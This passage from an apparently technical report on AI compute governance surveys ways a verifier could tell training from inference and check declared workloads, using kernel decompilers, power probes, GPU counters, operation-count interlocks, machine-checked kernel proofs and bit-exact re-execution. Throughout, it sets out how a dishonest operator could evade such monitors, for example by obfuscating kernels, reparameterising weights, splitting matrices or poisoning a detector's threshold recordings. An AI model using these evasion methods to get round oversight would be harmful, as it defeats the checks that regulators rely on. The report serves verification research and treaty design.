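Rahman and Tajdari also report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a program takes 13 to 54 times as long. They attribute this to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging kernels, not for continuous monitoring. A verifier could reduce the overhead by sampling. Wave tests claimed minimums using measurements from a single generated token, and profiling one token in 10,000 would slow a service by about half a per cent even at the highest overhead. But sampling works only if the operator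 can't tell which tokens the verifier will measure, and an operator would easily notice a token that took 54 times as long.

### Ordinary programs and evasive ones

These projects recovered different things and started with different advantages.

| System | What it recovers | What the user has or knows beforehand | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTD | Graph, dimensions and weights | The whole program, a way to run it and a valid input | Output of standard compilers |
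| NeuroDeX | The same, with approximate weights for integer formats | The same | Output of standard compilers |
| DeepSniffer | Layers, connections and dimensions | How common kernels behave on the GPU | Ordinary image networks |
| Wave | Whether a claim about size is true | The type of transformer and the claimed size | Ordinary transformers, and some with split layers |

For software that behaves normally, the semantic gap is closing. The decompilers come close to solving the problem for image networks on ordinary processors, and Wave suggests that a transformer's regular structure makes its size easy to estimate on a GPU. No one has yet done the same for large models that run on many chips. An honest operator needs these tools less, because it can keep the compiler's records and use them to label the kernels. All of these systems were built for inference, so to reconstruct a training program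 they would also have to recognise the backward pass and the optimiser step.

The strong semantic gap is still an open problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) observe in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that much of the research on inferring workloads starts with a known workload and measures its effects, mostly under cooperative conditions. A verifier has to infer the workload from its effects, and the operator may be trying to prevent that.

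The decompilers depend on conventions that compilers follow for convenience. An operator could break all of them, for example by merging unrelated functions, copying results to new addresses, or adding pointless instructions. Liu and colleagues left deliberate obfuscation to future work and suggested that developers could use it to protect their models from BTD. Li, Meng and colleagues accept that obfuscation could make most of NeuroDeX's analysis ineffective, although some methods might also slow the model down or make it less accurate.

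The assumption that one input is enough is even weaker. An operator could write a program that runs a small, permitted model when the input looks like a test and does something else otherwise. A decompiler that ran the program once, on a test-like input, would accurately describe the small model but miss the other behavior.

Mathematics provides some disguises that cost almost nothing. Suppose a model multiplies its data X by a matrix U and then by a matrix W, with no non-linear step in between. For any invertible matrix R,

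(XU)W = (X(UR))(R⁻¹W)

so the operator can calculate UR and R⁻¹W once, in advance, and store those instead of U and W. The model does the same amount of arithmetic and gives the same answers apart from rounding, but neither stored matrix matches the published one. A decompiler would recover the right architecture with unfamiliar weights. A verifier who suspected this trick could compare UW with the product of the stored matrices, since the two should be equal, but there are many other tricks to think of.

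Wave is the only one of the four whose tests include an attempt at evasion. The attack cuts a model's matrices into pieces so that the model looks smaller than it is. If an operator splits a 1024 by 4096 matrix into four 1024 by 1024 ones, the counters show four small products that could each belong to a narrower model. But the chip still has to load all 4.2 million weights, so a checker that adds up the pieces has a good chance of noticing. The published data for this test cover one unsplit version, three with everything split and ten with between one and five random splits, all at a single width. That is a reasonable start, but a real operator could also try narrower number formats, megakernels and useless extra work.

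Better analysis also would not help if the readings were false. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies this risk as the main weakness of the chip's own telemetry, because the operator controls the software that reads it. Nsight Compute has the same weakness when it runs on the operator's computer. WarpGuard's prototype even collects its trace from inside the process it observes.

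### What a successful interpreter learns

Companies that sell access to leading models often keep the models' sizes and designs secret. Anyone who runs an interpreter that can identify the architecture therefore learns a trade secret, and a decompiler that also extracts the weights gives its user a working copy of the model.

The information also helps attackers make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues got the particular wrong answer they wanted 14.6 to 25.5 per cent of the time without knowing the network's architecture, and 75.9 per cent of the time with the architecture their system had recovered. Liu and colleagues used the complete models that BTD recovered to find 151 times as many adversarial examples in 20 minutes as they could by only querying the programs.

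Checking a claim, as Wave does, reveals less because the answer can be a plain yes or no. How much stays secret then depends on how many claims the verifier can check. Each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers could narrow it by a factor of about a thousand if the counters are precise enough. Anyone who holds the raw counter readings can also work out the width directly. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and keep the readings inside something both sides trust.

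Rahman and Tajdari avoid much of this problem by using only coarse readings such as power and temperature, which give no direct access to a model's weights, training data or settings. But these readings also give a monitor less evidence to work with.

Honest operators also have good reasons to make their models hard to read. *CloakLM* (2026) obscures a model's layout in GPU memory to make the model harder for intruders to steal. The same protection would hinder a verifier, who couldn't treat it as a sign of cheating.

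## Can power draw and simple counters separate training from inference?

A monitor that only has to tell training from inference may not need to interpret kernels. Training affects a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use, and an operator can't change those as easily as a kernel's name. The answer would be coarse but useful for some rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, restricts training but not the use of existing models, so its inspectors would first want to know whether a chip is training anything. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for others above 10^22.

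### Why training leaves a trace

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power draw of NVIDIA GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, each forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power. The backward pass, which needs two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, was longer and more variable. The optimiser step followed one or more of these pairs, and the cycle repeated. Power also dropped at regular intervals, when the program paused to save a copy of the model.

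The optimiser step stands out because it does very little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. In the example layer from the first section, the forward product performs 5.5 × 10^11 operations and moves at least 256 megabytes, which is about 2,000 operations per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from main memory, so arithmetic speed limits the forward product. The simplest weight update reads a weight and its gradient, performs two operations and writes the weight back. In a 16-bit format, that is a third of an operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step.

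The update step therefore takes a larger share of the time (about 3 per cent) than of the operations (about 1/12,000). It moves 384 megabytes, which takes an H100 at least 0.12 milliseconds, while the layer's three matrix products take about 4 milliseconds at 40 per cent of peak speed. Popular optimisers also read and write running averages, and can move four or five times as much data.

During inference, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. It then writes the answer token by token (decoding), which draws less power because memory access limits its speed. So neither heavy arithmetic nor a drop in power proves that a chip is training. Rahman and Tajdari checked 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

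Power draw can also be periodic during inference. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, requests that started together tended to finish together, and power draw rose and fell with each new group. A classifier has to learn how the power patterns of training and inference differ over time.

### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide without slowing down the work: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

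They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how strongly the power draw repeated itself. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used these statistics to classify whether the chip was training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and almost as accurate with five-second windows.

That may not be accurate enough for a large data centre. The classifier labelled about 3 per cent of the windows without training as training. If 16,000 chips were all doing permitted work, at this rate it would wrongly flag about 490 of them in any half minute. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but a classifier that mislabels one kind of inference will probably keep mislabelling it. A regulator could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

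The classifier didn't always transfer well between chips. When trained on a single data-centre GPU, it was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on other data-centre GPUs, but when trained on a consumer GPU, it often got fewer than half the windows right on a data-centre one. Rahman and Tajdari think this hardly matters, because a regulator could collect examples from many kinds of chip. They trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, and its accuracy was above 99 per cent whichever model they left out.

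This is encouraging for future NVIDIA chips. But the study included no TPUs or other companies' GPUs, no run used more than eight chips, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

I put less weight on their argument that energy use reveals training. They point out that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that no operator can avoid this. But none of the nine counters records the number of tokens, and enough inference will use as much total energy as training. A total count of operations has the same weakness.

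### A probe on the power cable

A monitor can also measure power without relying on the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of fine-tuning. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, plain matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

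Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97 per cent accurate on language models it hadn't learned from, whereas always answering "training" would have scored 55 per cent. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when the sampling rate was cut from 10 million measurements a second to 38,000. The phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz, and the optimiser step was the easiest to recognise because it was quieter than the rest.

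All the inference recordings were of prefill, with no decoding. This made the test harder in one way, because prefill is almost the same work as the forward pass in training. But a chatbot also spends a lot of time decoding, which, like the optimiser step, is limited by memory. It's unclear how well the probe would work on a chip that serves a chatbot until someone repeats the test with decoding.

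The length of the recordings also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser step, but recordings of a large training run might not contain one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier trains on 16 million tokens per step. Each step takes 3.84 × 10^19 operations, or six seconds on 16,000 chips at the speed assumed before. A verifier would need recordings longer than five seconds, because a five-second recording could fall entirely between two updates.

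Some disguised training is harder to detect. The detection rate fell to 42.6 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, it fell to an estimated 30 to 74 per cent, or 48 to 88 per cent after they trained their classifier on other disguises.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a single meter on the building's power supply. In most large training runs, thousands of chips alternate in sync between computing and exchanging gradients. Their power draw falls by around 30 per cent during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second.

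This synchronisation makes the signal much stronger. If 16,000 chips each change their power draw by 100 watts in unison, the total changes by 1.6 megawatts. If their timing is independent, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by about 100 × √16,000 watts, or 13 kilowatts. On a single A100, which had no other chips to wait for, the researchers found that the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent.

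The length of a training step drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The paper's detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations, and needed only two meter readings a second.

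These results come from simulations, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres secret. The researchers based the training part on published measurements but had to design the inference part themselves, and they haven't compared it with real traces. They also say that the detector finds a periodic schedule, not training itself. Processing a large batch of documents overnight could produce a similar cycle without changing any weights. The chips' own power management, which caused a slow oscillation on the A100, could do the same.

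### Timing the chip's replies

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, wanted a method that didn't require the verifier to trust the chip or its host computer. An outside computer sends the chip a puzzle and times the reply, which comes later if the chip is busy with something else. They built three puzzles that load different parts of the chip: a search using hashes, a chain of calculations that must run in order, and a set of large matrix products.

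Their fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills part of it with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to free up space, the chip takes longer to read it. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds.

Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside language models doing inference, and larger models generally delayed the replies more. The researchers didn't try to distinguish training from inference, and they give no rates for false alarms or missed detections. So far, the method shows that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not why.

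The memory test might be more useful as a restriction. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the random data would leave 20 gigabytes free. That is enough for the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, with nothing to spare. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, so the same space would hold at most 1.25 billion parameters. Training a larger model would still be possible, but it would require more chips and be slower and more expensive. The random data would also take three-quarters of the memory away from people using the chip for permitted inference.

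### How much computation can a power meter rule out?

Recognising training is only part of the problem when a rule sets a limit on operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues studied how well a power meter can limit the amount of undeclared work, whatever its purpose. The energy a chip uses over some period is

E = rC + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is overhead, such as the power the chip draws when idle. The meter gives the verifier E, but not the other three.

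Energy use is hard to convert into an operation count because r, the energy per operation, varies so much. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Even when every operation used 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so 1,000 joules left after subtracting the overhead could correspond to anywhere from 4.6 × 10^14 to 9.1 × 10^14 operations.

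Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work could fit into this uncertainty, as a fraction of everything the chip could do in its declared number format. Their upper limit was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the undeclared work could use a narrower format, in which chips run faster. This limit combines several worst-case assumptions, but they also demonstrated 0.41 on real hardware. The limit fell to 0.059 when they assumed the verifier could re-run the declared work and had several other advantages.

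Even 0.059 would be a lot of computation in a large data centre. If the same fraction applied to 16,000 H100s, it would be about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in 12 days. Unlike this calculation, the classifiers use the shape of the power trace over time as well as the total energy. This helps them identify the kind of work, but the verifier still couldn't tell from an alarm how large the training run was.

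### What counts as training?

These classifiers learn from labelled examples, so their outputs depend on what the researchers labelled as training. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, training always meant fine-tuning an existing model of 4 to 21 billion parameters, with at least one complete optimiser step in the five seconds. Their working definition is roughly that a chip is training if it performs an optimiser step during measurement. This fits the ordinary meaning of "training" quite well but differs from the rules in several ways.

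The most obvious difference is scale. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a five-second recording covers 2 × 10^15 operations, and the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring is five million times higher. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, or 20 minutes on one chip. The classifier would correctly call this training, but the treaty would allow it without approval. The same is true of most fine-tuning, so even a perfect detector would raise many alarms about permitted work.

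The working definition can be too narrow for reinforcement learning. Chips that only generate answers perform no optimiser steps, so a classifier should label their work as inference, even though it can make up most of the computation that a rule counts as training. If the same chips also update the weights, the label depends on when the verifier measures them.

Some updates also leave no lasting change. Suppose a training run crashes and the developer goes back to a copy of the model saved an hour earlier. The chips performed optimiser steps during that hour, and a power trace would show them, but the finished model contains none of those changes. An engineer might also run a few hundred training steps to test new hardware and then delete the result. No measurement taken during the steps could show whether someone would later keep the weights, so a rule about finished models needs records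 of what happened to the weights.

Work that isn't training can also look like training. Researchers who want to know which words in a prompt influenced an answer sometimes run a backward pass without changing any weights. This produces much of the physical trace of training, but no optimiser step. A classifier could therefore raise a false alarm if it relied mainly on the backward pass, but should not if it relied on the optimiser step.

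### Which rules could use these signals?

Power draw and simple counters best suit a rule that forbids all training on certain chips, such as a cluster that a company has set aside for inference. A single optimiser step would break the rule, so the verifier wouldn't need to add anything up. Because of the false alarms, it would make sense to treat a positive result as a reason to inspect the chip, not as proof of a violation.

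For rules with a threshold, the signals are better at showing that a small job is below it than at measuring a large job. Suppose a monitor covers every chip in a building and detects training on only 50 H100s for one day. Even at peak speed, those chips could perform at most 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in 8-bit. Both figures are below the treaty's threshold of 10^22, so an inspector wouldn't need to investigate further, provided the monitor hadn't missed any training and no other chips had contributed by generating data. For a run near the threshold, the verifier would need an actual count of operations and a way to identify which chips took part.

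None of these signals would show what a model is for or how much its developer earns, but they might give some clues to its identity. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings to recover details of public transformers, such as their layers and attention heads. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used rapid power measurements to identify a model's family and variant.

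But many models share an architecture, and a fine-tuned copy normally performs the same operations as the original. The weights do have some effect on power. In the A100 experiments, changing only the numbers the chip multiplied altered the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two at the extremes. Two versions of a real model would differ far less, and none of these studies tested whether such copies can be distinguished.

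## Can the operator state the meaning and the verifier only check it?

The operator already knows which model each chip is running and why, so an agreement could require it to declare both. The verifier would then check whether the declaration is true instead of having to identify the workload itself. Paraverification similarly requires a guest operating system to explain changes that the hypervisor then checks.

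Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Suppose the operator declares that a chip multiplied the example layer's input A by its weights B and got C. Repeating the multiplication takes 5.5 × 10^11 operations. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut: pick a random vector r of zeros and ones, and compare A(Br) with Cr. That takes about 2.7 × 10^8 operations, some 2,000 times fewer. If even one entry of C is wrong, a random r exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 of them would miss it less than once in a million. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding causes trouble, as the end of this section explains.)

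In a declaration, the operator claims that the chip did the listed work and that it did nothing else. Freivalds' test only helps verify the first claim. The operator could do every declared multiplication correctly and use the rest of the chip's time for a secret training run.

### Ways to organise the checking

Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches, which ask different things of the operator.

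The most direct approach is to log everything and have people audit the logs. The audit exposes a lot of confidential detail and takes skilled engineers a long time. The operator could instead keep the logs sealed unless an incident calls for opening them, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

A second approach is to let developers use the chips only through a restricted programming interface. The interface could leave out functions needed for forbidden work, or require developers to enter the facts a rule depends on, such as the size of the model. This makes checking easy, but developers have to rewrite their software to fit the interface, and they would probably have to give up most of the custom kernels described earlier.

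Developers can keep their software if a program scans their kernels and usage data instead. The scanner could be a language model running inside the operator's own facility, so nothing leaks. But scanners make mistakes, and an innocent developer might have to reveal a secret project to clear itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest the developer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a harmless program. They also point out that an operator who passes one scan could still be caught later if a better scanner rereads the old logs.

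In the fourth approach, the operator declares a computation graph, and a trusted processor checks specific claims about it. The operator can submit the whole graph in advance or declare each operation as it happens. Mixture-of-experts models require the second method because each token's route is determined only as the model runs. The processor can recompute a random part of each result. Recomputing one entry of the example layer's output takes only about 16,000 operations.

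Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and each takes a kilobyte to describe. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the log every second. But ten kernels a second looks far too low for inference, where ordinary software can launch 280 kernels or more for each token. At 50 rounds of tokens a second, that is 14,000 kernels a second, so a practical log would have to store a repeated sequence once and count the repeats.

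### Counting operations across chips

One check that Petrie and Aarne work out in detail counts every operation that could have contributed to a piece of data. Each accelerator needs an interlock, a trusted component on the path by which data enters and leaves, and the interlock needs an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. The procedure is:

1. Switch the accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again. The interlock picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
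2. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its full log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and a count for each.
3. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If it already lists a session, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. If the chips had passed along a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, counting its own operations twice.

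A log entry for one chip takes about 28 bytes, so a log for 16,000 chips would take up less than half a megabyte. A chip may keep computing while its data is still going out, which would make the attached count too low. To allow for this, the interlock can add a margin to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds the margin.

Unlike a plain total, this method can distinguish the 65-day training run from the equally busy chatbot. During training, the chips exchange gradients repeatedly, so every log eventually lists all 16,000 sessions and a total of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the same chips serve a chatbot in separate groups of ten, each log gains only ten sessions, or about 2.25 × 10^22 operations, on top of those that produced the weights.

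An operator might cheat by taking data out of the system and bringing it back as if it were new, as with the mathematics problems from March. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all data that enters from outside, and an auditor must confirm either that people produced the data or that the hash is at least, say, three months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, an operator who chained ten runs together to reach 10^27 would have to wait three months between runs, which adds up to more than two years.

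The count can still be too high or too low. A chip that reads one small file from a finished training run inherits that run's whole total, even if the file made no difference. If a chip generates only bad training examples and never sends them, no other chip's log includes that work, though the European Commission would count it. The verifier sees session numbers, counts and hashes but no weights or code. But it has to trust each interlock's count of its own chip's operations, which might come from the counters or power readings whose weaknesses are described in earlier sections.

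### Approved kernels and proved kernels

The operator and verifier could also agree on an allowlist of kernel hashes, like the ones some hypervisors use for a guest's code. A trusted component would have to check each kernel when it loads, because the machine code may not exist before then, and prevent anyone from changing the code afterwards. Each driver upgrade could require a new list.

A kernel's hash covers only its code, so a megakernel that interprets instructions read from memory has the same hash whatever those instructions are. The verifier also needs a reason to approve a kernel, which is hard to find if the operator wrote the kernel recently. Machine-checked proofs could provide that reason.

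Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, present a system in which AI agents prove that a kernel computes the same thing as a short PyTorch description. Lean, a proof-checking program, checks every step. For a kernel K and a description S, the theorem is roughly:

*For every input x, and every starting state of the machine that holds x in the agreed place, K finishes without a fault and leaves S(x) in the agreed output region.*

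A test can only sample this statement, whereas a proof covers every input. The work goes as follows:

1. Before any kernel arrives, people define a model of the GPU in Lean, including the meaning of each instruction, and compare it with real hardware.
2. A fixed translator converts the kernel into that model. It rejects any kernel with an instruction it doesn't cover.
3. Lean checks that no thread writes to a location that another thread is using at the same stage. In one example, a kernel copies part of a matrix into shared memory, multiplies it, and copies in the next part. If the programmer forgets to make the threads wait for each other, one may overwrite numbers that another is still reading. The kernel could pass every test anyway, because the threads usually happen to finish in the right order.
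4. An agent reorganises the line-by-line model into loops and larger segments, and proves that the two versions are equal.
5. Agents prove that the segments together produce the result in the PyTorch description.

If an agent makes a mistake, the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels in the main test, including a version of FlashAttention, and read an average of 107 million tokens for each. A smaller model, GLM 5.3, proved 10 of 12 simpler kernels written in PTX. Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in kernels that had passed, and the system rejected all 42. Of ten kernels adapted from public AI software, the system proved nine and found a real but harmless timing error in the tenth.

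The current version would be of little use for a large training run. It rejects the 16-bit format that most such runs use (bfloat16), all 8-bit formats, and the asynchronous instructions that the fastest recent kernels depend on. It also treats numbers as exact, so the proofs don't cover rounding. Zhang and colleagues expect they can add the missing instructions.

A subtler limit, and a more important one for catching cheats, is that the theorem covers only the agreed output region, so a kernel can write elsewhere without violating it. An operator could therefore submit a kernel that multiplies two matrices correctly but also does secret work and stores the result of that work outside the region. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a correct product, but a verifier would need a further proof that the kernel writes nowhere else.

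*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) handles newer instructions by combining tests with proofs. Its system first runs the compiled kernel repeatedly with small random delays to check whether thread timing affects the result. An agent then rewrites the kernel and a trusted reference as much simpler programs, which must match the originals bit for bit on every test. Finally, agents translate the simple programs into a language designed for proofs and show that both compute the same formula.

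They tried this on 100 AI-written kernels that had already passed a standard benchmark's tests. Two of them were empty programs. Of the 14 kernels that went through the whole process, the method produced a proof for 11, in a median time of 2 hours 23 minutes. Two of the other three used instructions the proof language lacked, and the third replaced an exponential with an approximation, so it computed a different formula. The method also worked on heavily optimised kernels for part of a transformer layer, but it produced no proof for any of the three megakernels.

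Only tests connect the proof to the compiled kernel, so a dishonest operator could use a kernel that behaves normally unless its input contains a certain rare pattern, which random tests would almost never include. LARK's proofs rule this out for the declared output, but they cover fewer kernels.

Even a perfect proof would only establish what one kernel computes, as a match on an allowlist does. A proof that a kernel returns AB holds whether the kernel is used for a forward pass or for the weight gradient AᵀG. The proof gives the verifier a reliable label, "matrix product", for a kernel it has never seen before, and the verifier can use such labels to check a declared computation graph. Whoever checks the proof has to read the kernel, which may be a trade secret, but doesn't need the weights or the training data.

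### Comparing a chip with a recording of permitted work

A verifier can look for undeclared work without reading any code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 while it idled, ran a small language model, and trained one. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work (prefill, decoding and idling) and flags anything that looks different. The classifiers in the previous section, by contrast, learn from examples of both training and inference.

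The detector, an isolation forest, describes each five-second window of current with 25 numbers and splits the windows into groups at random values of those numbers. An unusual window soon ends up alone in a group and gets a high score. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed in a second set of recordings of permitted work.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On the main test day, it caught all 188 cases of training hidden inside ordinary inference, usually within about 3 seconds. The cases lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

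For 8.35 of those hours, though, the chip was idle. The rest included less than half an hour of decoding, too little to rule out six false alarms an hour, and no prefill. Even at the idle chip's rate, 16,000 idle chips would produce about 1,900 alarms an hour. The disguises also weren't designed to fool this detector, and the model had only 168 million parameters.

The bigger difficulty is that the reference recording has to include every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of both the recordings the detector learned from and those used to set its threshold, the detector raised the alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. That makes it useless, but everyone would notice. The result was worse when the detector learned only from decoding but the threshold recordings still included idling. Idling then scored so high that it pushed the threshold above the scores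 for training. The detector missed all 188 hidden cases and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

A dishonest operator could cause the same failure on purpose. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows (about 28 minutes) of recordings used to set the detector's threshold was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. Testing the detector with obvious training would not have revealed the problem, because it still caught more than 99 per cent of that. Only a test that resembled the hidden training would have done so.

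So the verifier must know what the chip is doing during the recording, which is the problem the recording was meant to solve. This is easier for a few hours than for a year, because inspectors can be present and control the software. But they would have to come back several times, because a short reference recorded on one day flagged 29 per cent of ordinary decoding on other days.

An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a weather simulation or an innocent software update. For some rules, missed violations are more worrying than false alarms. An operator that has declared a chatbot could use the same chips to generate answers for a secret reinforcement-learning run, and the current should look the same. The verifier needs the list of permitted workloads, access for the recording sessions and a probe on the power cable. It doesn't see weights or prompts,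 although detailed power measurements can reveal something about a model's design.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for individual kernels, checking a GPU's performance counters against readings from known good runs. The software runs a tiny marker program before and after each kernel. The marker leaves a recognisable spike in one counter, so each kernel can be checked separately. In one test, an attack made a small image-recognition network skip a layer, and the trace showed seven kernels instead of eight. Across four networks, the method caught 95 per cent of such attacks and raised false alarms in 2 per cent of normal runs. Very short kernels were harder to check, with false alarms in up to 25 per cent of runs.

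ShadowScope protects a GPU's owner from an outside attacker, and it assumes that the counters are trustworthy and the markers are in the right places. An operator under inspection controls the software that places the markers and could put one in front of any kernel, so a verifier could use this method only if something else protected the markers and the counters.

### Running some of the work again

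The most thorough check is to repeat the declared work and compare the results. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). As Petrie and Aarne describe it, a chip would take snapshots of its memory at random times and store their hashes securely. The developer would later hand over the full snapshots, which must match the hashes, and the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next.

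Repeating everything would need as many chips as the original work, but a random sample is enough. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records there are. Suppose an operator with 16,000 H100s hides a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, by recording it as chatbot traffic. The chips can perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so roughly 0.5 per cent of the year's recorded work is false. If the verifier samples records in proportion to their computation, 600 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the hidden run.

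Training records are harder to check than chatbot records. For the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, a snapshot takes up about 6.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 80 H100s. Those 80 chips would need 20 minutes to repeat one six-second step of the original run. Hourly snapshots would take about 10 petabytes of storage over the 65 days, and repeating the steps between two of them would take the 80 chips eight days. More frequent snapshots make each check faster but need more storage.

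In this form, Shavit's audit shows the auditor the model. Cankaya tries to avoid that in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices on the network cables send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. When the verifier picks some hashes to check, the operator puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers in the operator's own building. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust different computers, which each arrange for the work to be repeated and then compare verdicts. By default, only the verdict leaves the sealed set.

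The chips that repeat the work don't receive the claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it. Software inside the sealed environment can also read the prompts and answers, which contain evidence of what a model is being used for that kernels and counters don't. It could find a request for help with a cyberattack, but it still might not be able to tell an army's lorry count from a haulage company's. A computer could also leak one bit to the verifier by failing deliberately, so Cankaya would limit the number of failures allowed before someone investigates.

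### When should two results match exactly?

Honest runs differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In one 16-bit format, (65504 − 65504) + 1 gives 1, but 65504 + (−65504 + 1) gives 0, because −65503 rounds to −65504. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two lists of four numbers whose exact product is 0.002. An A100 gave 0.0020, and an L40S gave 0.

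The verifier could accept answers that are close enough. *DiFR* (2025) argues that this kind of statistical comparison remains necessary when an operator may use several kinds of chip and software. But a dishonest operator could use the tolerance to hide, for example, a secret message in the model's choice of words or a modified kernel that leaves time for other work.

Exact comparison turns out to be possible surprisingly often. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that a system with specially designed kernels gave identical results on two H100 machines every time, and never gave identical results on an A100 and an H100. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software is usually repeatable too, without special settings, if the operator records five things:

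- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the model was divided among chips
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the number of requests processed together at each step

The verifier doesn't need the same chip as the operator. Badash and colleagues worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix products exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya did the same for complete transformer blocks. In one attention block, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. Such emulation is slow, but sampling keeps the work small. Checking 3,200 requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 could do in less than three hours.

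Rounding can even help the verifier. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the software may choose a different kernel, which changes the last digits of the declared answers. But for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that prefill gave the same digits whatever the batch size, so extra requests wouldn't change them. Some companies now write kernels that give the same digits at every batch size, which would also hide extra requests, so a treaty might have to require kernels whose digits vary with batch size.

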